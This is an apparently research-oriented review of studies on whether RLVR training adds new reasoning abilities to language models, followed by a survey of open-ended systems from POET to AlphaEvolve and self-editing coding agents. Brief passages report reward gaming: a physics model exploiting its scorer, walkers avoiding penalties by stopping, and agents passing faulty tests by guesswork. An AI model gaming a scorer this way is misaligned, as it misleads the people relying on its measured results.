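Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a wide range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mostly using trained versions that other teams had released. For mathematics, they tested four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and a maths-specialised Qwen model, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME, an American competition. They also tested models on programming and questions about images.

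The trained models did better when they had one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. One trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points with one attempt and also fell behind when both were given more.

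Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had found no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. The base models assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have written those solutions themselves. Six training algorithms gave similar results, so the pattern probably doesn't come from a flaw in one of them.

By contrast, distilled models, which learn to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, could solve problems that their base models could not. This difference makes sense because RLVR selects among attempts the model produced itself, while distillation trains it on solutions it might never have produced.

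Other research also suggests that RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) lists earlier studies in which training on a single problem, or with rewards that had no sound connection to correctness, produced much of the usual improvement. A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem, so most of that improvement must have come from knowledge it already had.

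### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The weakness of pass@k in mathematics is that a checker accepts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would get 0.1% of the problems right in one attempt, but 23% in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the AIME, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results also support their conclusion, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

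In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed much more of the result to guessing. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct, complete reasoning. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning before the answer.) They used an 8-billion-weight model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its judgements by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

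The trained model in that comparison, DAPO-Qwen-32B, appears to be one that Yue and colleagues had also tested and found to be overtaken by its base model. The two teams therefore reached opposite conclusions from the same kind of comparison because they scored it differently. Neither result settles the question, since Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a handful of AIME problems. Wen and colleagues covered many more attempts, but their judge may mark down a base model for skipping steps or writing untidily, even when its idea is right.

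They also give a mathematical reason why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these are about +0.97 and −0.24. Training therefore favours sound reasoning, even though the checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning, as long as sound reasoning is more likely to lead to a correct answer. That condition could fail in practice, for example if sound solutions are so long that the model often runs out of space before answering.

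The theorem assumes that each group of attempts includes both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems on which every attempt fails. It explains how a model that sometimes reasons well can learn to do so more often, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' main claim. The two teams disagree about how often the base model's rare correct answers come from valid reasoning.

### How far training can reach in theory

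RLVR often includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. If training worked perfectly, with unlimited attempts on each problem, a success rate of p would change to

p′ = p e^β / (p e^β + 1 − p)

Here e is about 2.718, and β (unrelated to Wen and colleagues' β) sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. With β = 5, a success rate of 1% rises to 60%, and a rate of 0.01% rises to about 1.5%. A success rate of zero stays at zero, because this kind of training multiplies existing probabilities.

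This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a language model's success rate is almost never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, unless the software cuts off unlikely choices. In practice, a correct solution has to turn up within a feasible number of attempts. Wu and colleagues show that a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts, but a 56% chance in 8,192.

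Whether an ability is new is therefore a matter of degree. If training raised a model's success rate on a problem from one in a billion to one in ten, saying the base model could already solve it would be unhelpful. Yue and colleagues' result is interesting because their base models caught up with the trained models within hundreds of attempts.

The formula also implies that ideal training would never reduce any success rate, so it can't explain why trained models fail on problems their base models could solve. Zhou attributes these losses to small groups of attempts. When a model solves a problem one time in a hundred, most groups contain no success, so training does nothing to preserve that rare solution. Training on easier problems changes the same weights and makes the model rely even more on the approaches it already uses most. The rare solution may become too unlikely to appear before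 training can reward it.

To test this explanation, Zhou changed how training treated difficult problems. The software checked whether the base model could solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. If so, training went ahead as usual; otherwise, the software only penalised the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour on that problem. Over three training runs with a 7-billion-weight model, this improved both its single-attempt results and the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. Some of the loss that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore avoidable, though Zhou says the change preserves rare solutions and doesn't discover ones the base model lacks.

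### Training for longer

A team that included Nvidia researchers suggested in 2025 that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too narrow a range of tasks. Its method, ProRL, trains a small model for much longer on a mixture of tasks, with several adjustments to keep the model exploring. The team reported that this training expanded the set of problems the model could solve.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, later tested the trained models on about 3,400 questions in mathematics, science, logic, programming and general knowledge. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Losses also exceeded gains for each of the seven other trained models they examined.

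Some of the improvements behind these totals were large. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, ProRL's success rate in one attempt was 96% and the base model's was 12%, although both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a one-dimensional version of ARC, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. These results are the best signs that longer training can add abilities. Other puzzles repeated the pattern that Yue and colleagues had found. On one about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% in one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% at 1,024.

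Some of the recorded losses may not reflect a loss of ability. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts at each, and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. That is a gap of three problems out of 30, and random guessing would solve nearly all of them in that many attempts. A model that tries fewer different wrong answers could therefore score lower without being worse at mathematics. This objection is weak for programming and for puzzles with long answers.

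A model can also gain abilities during training and then lose them. On two of the benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that the range of problems the model could solve grew for a while and then shrank below its starting size. Comparing the model only before and after training would miss such gains.

### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to give the model a learning signal on problems where all its attempts fail. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and repeated three steps in each of three rounds:

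1. Let the model try each training problem 256 times, to find the ones it rarely or never solves.
2. Fine-tune it on a teacher model's written solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems.
3. Continue with RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

Averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a set of 500 other competition problems, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points from the base models, whereas it fell by half a point with ordinary RLVR. The large gain from so few examples suggests that a model may need only a little help with a problem before RLVR can take over. If a worked solution raises the success rate from almost nothing to just 5%, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain a success that training can reward.

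The size of the gain is less certain than the average makes it look. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and on the larger set of 500 problems the average gain was about 5.5 points. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low. One base model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt and only 15.2% of the set of 500, although its developers had already trained it to reason and Wen and colleagues had relied on it to judge other models' mathematical reasoning. The researchers don't state how much text they allowed per attempt. The models may have run out of space before answering, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

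The experiment also had no version that used the teacher's solutions without the later RLVR, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher and how much from the choice of practice problems.

Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight model on the same dataset of mathematics problems, one by imitating written solutions and the other by RLVR. Imitation maintained or widened the range of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while RLVR narrowed it on four. On the Minerva benchmark, the RLVR model solved more problems with one attempt (41% to 36%), but the imitation model solved more with 256 attempts (67% to 55%).

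### Agents that look things up

A model might also extend its range by learning to combine skills it already has, which using a search tool often requires. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director before it can search for that person's nationality. Extra attempts can't replace the second search, because the agent needs the first result to write the second query.

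In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 200 questions that required searching. They gave the base and trained agents 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Type of question (100 of each) | Base agent solved | Trained agent solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, without a search tool** | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
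| **Two independent searches** | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| **Second search depends on the first** | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On questions with dependent searches, the base agent scored slightly higher than the trained agent when each had one attempt, at 36.3% compared with 33.5%. The trained agent moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. This reverses the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training widened what the agent could do.

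That conclusion rests on very few questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The training didn't cover mathematics, and three mathematics questions changed in each direction, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

The researchers' own analysis also suggests that the agent improved without learning new methods. They found that training made it favour the approaches it already had that more often led to correct answers. Most of the change was in how it reasoned about the search results. The base agent might therefore have solved the extra questions if given a few hundred more attempts. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to think that training benefits agents differently from models that only write an answer, and a larger test would be worth running.

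### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most studies of pass@k don't mention that developers limit how much a model can write. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero, so a model that learns to be brief can improve its score without getting any better at solving problems.

Yang separated these effects in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, comparing each with the reasoning model it started from. Each model made eight attempts at every problem. The analysis divides the change in pass@1 into three parts:

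- **Finishing** is the part that comes from answering before the limit more often.
- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more often when the model does finish.
- **Reach** is the score the trained model gains on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the score the base model achieves on problems where the reverse happened.

Subtracting the reverse cases matters because eight attempts can easily miss a problem that a model solves one time in ten.

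For the problems that don't count towards reach, the calculation is

change in score = (change in finishing rate × trained model's accuracy when it finishes) + (base model's finishing rate × change in accuracy)

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 82% of those right, for a score of 73.8%. Finishing more attempts accounts for 24.6 points of the 25.8-point gain (0.30 × 0.82), and greater accuracy on finished attempts accounts for only 1.2 points (0.60 × 0.02).

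Yang measured changes in physics and mathematics scores at limits of roughly 4,000 and 8,000 word pieces, and 82% of those changes came from whether models finished their answers within the limit. Base models recovered much of the difference when they were allowed longer answers. On one set of problems where training had helped at the shorter limit, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 word pieces.

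When the base model had enough space to finish, reinforcement learning mostly improved reliability, which rose on physics for all 16 such models. Yang used a language model to look for the decisive steps in problems that the base model sometimes solved. In 26 cases with such a step, the base model had written the same step in at least one of its own attempts. It often wrote the step even in wrong solutions but failed to carry it through.

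Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem and found that only five reflected real differences in physics. In most of the others, the base model solved the problem when given more attempts, the difference disappeared when both models tried again, or the checker had rejected a correct answer because of its form.

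The definition of reach is strict, however, because it leaves out problems that the base model never solved if it failed to finish even one attempt. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain for models whose base usually finished, and a third for the others. If they counted as new abilities, ProRL's second version would have a reach of 6.7 points. Yang argues against counting them because the base model's attempts contained the deciding step in 56 of 57 cases examined. But a model can write down a useful step without solving the problem, and for models whose base usually finished, the base solved only 8% of these problems even when allowed 64,000 word pieces. The evidence that reinforcement learning rarely adds abilities is good, but the true reach may be higher than 2.1 points.

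Yang is the only author, and the analysis of individual steps relied largely on a language model. The main physics set contained only problems that another model could sometimes solve, which left less room for new abilities to appear. A harder set without this restriction gave a similar result, with a reach of at most 1.8 points.

### Where the results conflict

Several of the studies counted problems that only one of the two models solved:

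| Comparison | Problems compared | Attempts at each | Solved only after training | Solved only before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wu and colleagues: ProRL, second version** | 3,404 | 1,024–16,384 | 48 | 175 |
| **Cai and colleagues: five models with a teacher** | 2,800 | 256 | 226 | 38 |
| **Zhai and colleagues: dependent searches** | 100 | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| **Yang: 18 models on physics** | 5,400 | 8 | 128 | 153 |

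The second and fourth rows count a problem once for each model. Some of Cai and colleagues' counts don't match their percentages, so the size of their result is less clear than its direction. For one base model, they report 86 unsolved problems, but the percentages imply about 53.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different measures. Wen and colleagues measured how often a correct answer came with sound reasoning, Yang measured where the gain in a single attempt came from, and Yue and colleagues measured the range of problems solvable in many attempts. A model can improve on the first two measures while solving a narrower range of problems. All these studies support the view that RLVR makes models more reliable, and most found that, without a teacher, it lets them solve few problems that the base model couldn't.

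Other results do conflict. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 for Cai and colleagues' Llama model on all three benchmarks, as expected from Yue and colleagues' results. But it raised pass@256 for their Qwen3-8B model on all three, by between 4.7 and 24.4 points. The Qwen model's learning to finish its answers could explain the increase, but nobody has tested this.

Learning from written solutions also gave mixed results. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it widened the range of problems the model could solve. Zhai and colleagues trained a search agent to imitate 200 expert demonstrations. On questions where each search depends on earlier results, the agent could then answer three that it couldn't before, but could no longer answer seven that it had. It also used far fewer different searches, so it may have copied a narrow routine. The quality and variety of the examples probably matter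 more than whether a model learns by imitation or by reward.

Yang's own training experiment is harder to reconcile with Cai and colleagues' success. Yang gave an 8-billion-weight model the missing first steps of difficult physics problems in five ways, including hints and a teacher's full solutions. Four of these showed no clear benefit over ordinary RLVR on new problems, and Yang couldn't evaluate the fifth because the model learned to exploit the scorer. However, Yang ran each version only once, with little training, and measured average scores, while Cai and colleagues' main result was pass@256. The two experiments don't settle when a teacher's help extends to problems the teacher hasn't shown.

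### From small models to leading ones

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights. To repeat them on a leading commercial system, researchers would need access to the model from before RLVR, which companies rarely provide. Any conclusion about the leading systems of 2026 is therefore an inference.

Some of the reasoning applies to models of any size, since a group in which every attempt fails gives GRPO no signal. But a stronger base model has fewer problems on which every attempt fails, and a developer with more computing power can use larger groups, longer training and rewards for partial progress. In Yang's physics tests, four of the five models with at least 7 billion weights had more reach than any smaller one. The difference was only about a percentage point, and part of it came from how the checker treated correct answers in an unexpected form. It would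 be wrong to assume that RLVR adds nothing to leading models, or that their large improvements since 2024 came from new abilities it created.

A limit on what one round of training can add also doesn't imply a limit on what many rounds can add. Once a model solves a problem reliably, it may occasionally solve a harder one that it couldn't solve before, and further training can build on that success. Cai and colleagues used this idea in their three rounds. No one knows yet whether the process continues for hundreds of rounds without a teacher, and that question matters more for open-endedness than the result of any single round.

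A teacher's solution and the pages an agent finds with a search tool both add information from outside the model, so neither Cai and colleagues' gains nor Zhai and colleagues' show that a model can extend its range by practice alone. Ordinary RLVR also adds outside information through the answer key, which is one reason the information bound for closed programs doesn't apply to it. But it adds very little. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, learning whether one attempt succeeded provides only about 0.08 bits on average, and a written solution can provide far more.

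The most capable model may have no better teacher to learn from. It then has to get information from other sources, such as experiments, people, or opponents that improve along with it, as in self-play.

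## Systems built to keep producing new things

A learner without a teacher needs a steady supply of problems slightly beyond its current ability. Several research groups have built systems that generate such problems themselves. The early systems, which worked in simulated worlds, are no longer current, but they ran long enough to show what stopped them.

### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

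*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which small neural networks learn to control a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional simulation. Each walker has its own obstacle course. Five kinds of setting define a course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

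POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. Create new courses. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can make copies of the course with random changes. It discards any copy on which the walker scores below 50 or above 300, and favours those least like earlier courses. When the list of active courses is full, the oldest drop out.
2. Train the walkers. For each course, POET tries 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and moves the weights towards the versions that scored best.
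3. Transfer walkers. At intervals, POET tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than a course's own walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The lower limit of 50 points keeps out hopeless tasks, the kind that give ordinary RLVR nothing to learn from.

In each of three runs, POET looked for a better walker about 19,000 times and found one about half the time. One walker learned to move across flat ground without standing up fully. A copy of it, placed on a course with stumps, had to learn to stand and jump. POET later moved this copy back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349 points, compared with 309 for the original walker after the same amount of training. When the researchers switched off transfers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

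The researchers also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. Gradually raising the difficulty towards a target course also failed on the harder courses. These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course it had already invented and solved. They are good evidence that indirect routes can lead to skills that direct training misses, but not that POET could solve a course someone else had chosen.

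The original POET eventually ran out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted a course as new only if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far and POET later solved it. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because a few kinds of regular obstacle allow only a limited number of different courses.

The team then replaced the fixed settings with a small neural network that computes the height of the ground at each horizontal position. Random changes can add parts to this network, so the terrain can become increasingly intricate. Because no list of settings describes these terrains, the team also needed a new way to compare them. Enhanced POET ranks all the walkers on each course and treats two courses as different if they produce different rankings. A walker that keeps one leg raised might come last on flat ground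 but first among high stumps. With three walkers, the ranks are scaled to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the distance between two courses that rank them in opposite orders is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand that stumps matter, which partly answers the objection that they must specify in advance what to look at.

With these changes, the count rose throughout runs of 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly after 30,000. The researchers still expected it to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only limited kinds of ground.

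### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world. Each task combines a landscape with a game, which consists of a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. AdA may not be shown the rules, in which case it has to discover them by trying things out.

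AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. During testing its weights stay constant, but its memory carries over from one trial to the next. If one combination of objects leads to a dead end, it can try another in the next trial.

Before training began, the team combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. At any given moment, most of these would have been too easy or too hard to teach AdA much, so the training software kept an archive of useful ones:

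1. It drew a random task from the pool and let AdA try it.
2. It estimated how far AdA fell short of the best result it could have achieved.
3. If the shortfall was larger than the smallest one in the archive, the new task replaced that one.
4. It trained AdA on tasks from the archive, drawing new candidates from time to time.

The tasks in the archive became more complex as AdA improved, although the software did not select for complexity.

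The team compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks that were not in the training pool. Both improved over repeated trials at about the same rate, though the human players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. A pool of 25 billion tasks can therefore leave out something people find easy, because all the tasks combine the same ingredients.

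AdA's performance levelled off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of its tasks and the size of its network. The AdA team's experiments fit that explanation. Agents trained on the full pool of tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million of them, and the larger network benefited more from the extra tasks.

### Voyager's curriculum and skill library

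POET and AdA improve by changing weights. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, a different team, left the weights alone and stored what their agent learned as computer programs. Voyager plays Minecraft, a game without a set goal in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. It uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in three roles:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task. Its prompt describes the agent's surroundings and possessions, lists the tasks it has completed or failed, and gives the overall aim of discovering "as many diverse things as possible".
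2. GPT-4 writes a program to carry out the task. The prompt includes the five most relevant programs from a library of earlier successes. The program runs in the game, and any error messages go into the next prompt.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 acts as a critic and judges whether the agent has completed the task. If so, Voyager adds the program to the library. If not, the critic suggests a correction. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

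In Voyager, a program for making a stone shovel can call an earlier one for making sticks, so skills build on one another. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 iterations, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made a diamond tool, the most advanced kind in the test, in one of three runs.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system. With tasks in random order, the number of items it found fell by 93%. Without the critic it fell by 73%, and without the library progress tended to level off later in the run. The version that used GPT-4 to write code found 5.7 times as many items as the version that used the weaker GPT-3.5.

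These results support the design, but Voyager's curriculum deliberately drew on what GPT-4 had already learned about Minecraft from the internet, where people have written a great deal about the game. Minecraft's developers had also decided which items existed, so there was a finite number to find, though finding them all would have taken a long time.

### Program search with language models

Later systems used language models to search for programs whose results were new to people as well. The first was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in January 2024. It evolves programs that construct mathematical objects. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it produced larger cap sets (collections of points in a particular kind of grid, with no three in a line) than any previously known. It also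 found better rules for packing items into as few containers as possible.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to many more kinds of problem. The user has to supply instructions for the task, an initial program and a scorer, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

Matrix multiplication gives a good example of how it works. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 7 multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve looked for something better by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods. One cycle goes like this:

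1. Sample parents. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Propose a change. A language model reads the code and suggests an edit, such as a different way to choose starting values or a search that restarts more often.
3. Run the scorer. The edited program runs and produces a multiplication method. The scorer checks that the method is correct and counts its multiplications.
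4. Store the result. If the program works and ranks highly enough, it goes into the database and can become a parent.

AlphaEvolve's database also keeps programs that are quite different from the current best one, because a promising approach may score badly at first. The system can keep separate populations of programs, or save the best program of each length or level of complexity.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Its most widely known method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The percentage reduction grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 12.2 billion multiplications (48⁶) instead of about 13.8 billion (49⁶), which is 12% fewer,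 although the running time also depends on the additions and the hardware.

AlphaEvolve's language models don't learn during the search, so progress accumulates only in the database. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's weights to the problem at hand.

### Sixty-seven problems

A single record could result from a lucky choice of problem. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including some for the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

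The rediscoveries are weaker evidence of novelty than the improvements, because the language models may have read about the known constructions. They still indicate that the method works on more than a few favourable cases. The trial covers only part of mathematics, because AlphaEvolve needs problems for which a program can score a candidate solution.

Other teams have reproduced the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026) reported progress on ω, the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. The researchers had written a program that calculates an upper limit on ω, and AlphaEvolve improved the program. Each candidate version took about five hours to run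 and started from the best solution its parent had found.

All of these searches try to improve a score that someone else chose. When the score stops improving, the search has nothing more to do until a person supplies another problem. The broad trial produced varied results partly because four mathematicians had set up 67 different searches.

### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies evolutionary search to the harness of a coding agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead:

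1. Select an agent from an archive.
2. Have the agent edit its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works as a coding agent, and otherwise discard it.

The archive keeps agents that are not the current best because an agent with a mediocre score may contain a tool that becomes useful several generations later. POET keeps many courses for the same reason.

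The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the improvement came from changes to the code around it.

SWE-bench has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark. The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Neither fault easily explains the DGM's gain. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so an agent could score well above 50% without solving them. The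 first and last agents also used the same model, so any exposure to the problems in training was the same for both. The faults matter more for a longer search, because as scores approach the ceiling, an agent can gain more by guessing what a faulty test requires than by writing better code.

The DGM could edit an agent's code but not the procedure that maintained the archive and selected parents. Its successors have loosened this and other restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents and an earlier system called Gödel Agent can change the procedure they use to make changes.

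*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls these last two "fully open-ended" and cites their gains in several fields. Those gains show that the improvements are general, but they don't show that the improvements would continue, so the label goes further than the evidence.

### A world without a score

*TerraLingua* sets no target at all. Its agents live on a grid, where they gather energy, exchange messages, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that stay on the grid after they die, and later agents can read and revise these texts. The weights of the language models that run the agents don't change, so anything the population learns has to be stored in the texts.

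The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of texts that branched as agents built on earlier ones. Runs differed greatly, and the researchers traced some of the differences to particular inventions. This is evidence that lasting records let a population of models accumulate something even though the models themselves don't change.

It is harder to judge how much of this was new. The models had learned from human writing, which often describes laws, councils and shared stores of food, so an attempt at government may repeat a pattern from that writing in a new setting.

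### When models have the same ideas

If language models keep repeating the same few ideas, any system that relies on them for variety will produce new things more slowly. *Artificial Hivemind* raised this concern by reporting that single models repeat themselves and that different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, it reported that responses to the request "write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters.

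Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the main results of *Artificial Hivemind* and disagreed with three of them. They found that several kinds of analysis contradicted the two clusters. They also argued that the original comparison was too easy, because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. With a stricter comparison, much of the apparent sameness disappeared, but some remained. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the remedy had to come from training. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

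Even moderate repetition can be costly in a long run. Suppose a model draws each proposal independently, and ten common ideas account for 99% of its proposals, while 1,000 rare ideas share the remaining 1% equally. The expected number of different ideas is then:

| Proposals | Common ideas found | Rare ideas found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| **1,000** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **10,000** | 10 | 95 | 105 |

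The system needs 100 times as many proposals to find about ten times as many ideas. Using several models helps less if they all propose the same ten ideas most often.

In the systems described here, new proposals depend on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs into the prompt, and Voyager lists what it has already done. Once a rare idea is in the archive, the model can start from it, which makes similar ideas more likely. Measurements of repeated answers to one fixed prompt therefore underestimate how long such a system could keep producing new ideas. A better test would follow one archive over thousands of cycles and measure how often a new entry differed in kind from everything before it.

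### The systems compared

| System | What it varies | What it keeps | What scores it | What people fixed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **POET** | Courses and walkers' weights | Active courses, their walkers and an archive | Points for crossing a course | Five kinds of setting, points, thresholds | Few new courses after about 20,000 iterations |
| **Enhanced POET** | The same, with terrain drawn by a network | The same | The same; rankings of walkers measure novelty | The walker's body, the 2D world, points | Still adding courses when runs ended at 60,000 |
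| **AdA** | Choice of tasks and the agent's weights | An archive of useful tasks | Whether the agent meets the task's goal | 25 billion tasks and the ingredients for them | Began to level off after about a month |
| **Voyager** | Tasks and programs | A library of working programs | A second copy of GPT-4 | The overall aim, the game, the model | 63 items when the 160-iteration test ended |
| **AlphaEvolve** | Program code | A database of programs | A program the user supplies | The problem, initial program and scorer | Separately on each problem, once the score stops rising |
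| **DGM** | The agent's own code | An archive of agents | Programming benchmarks | The model, benchmarks and selection of parents | 50% on SWE-bench when the run ended |
| **TerraLingua** | Agents' behaviour and texts | Texts that outlast their writers | Nothing inside the world; a model describes the logs | The grid, energy rules and models | No common end point; runs diverged |

### Whether the scorer is the main limit

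A programming language can express any algorithm, and a language model can suggest endless edits, so the scorer may be the only thing limiting these systems. Experience with AlphaEvolve gives this idea some support. The mathematicians who ran the 67-problem trial usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, and they recognized many of the requirements only after seeing unsatisfactory results. *CodeEvolve* also supports the idea, because a different team using openly available models could match many of the published results once it had the scorers.

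A scorer has to rank attempts as well as check whether they are correct. One that only passes or fails each attempt has the same weakness here as in RLVR. The matrix search works partly because candidates can be ranked while they are still far from a record.

A fast scorer may also be slightly wrong. In the work on ω, the evolving program used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers then recalculated the final answer with exact fractions, rounding every remaining approximation in the safe direction, so that a rounding error couldn't be mistaken for a discovery.

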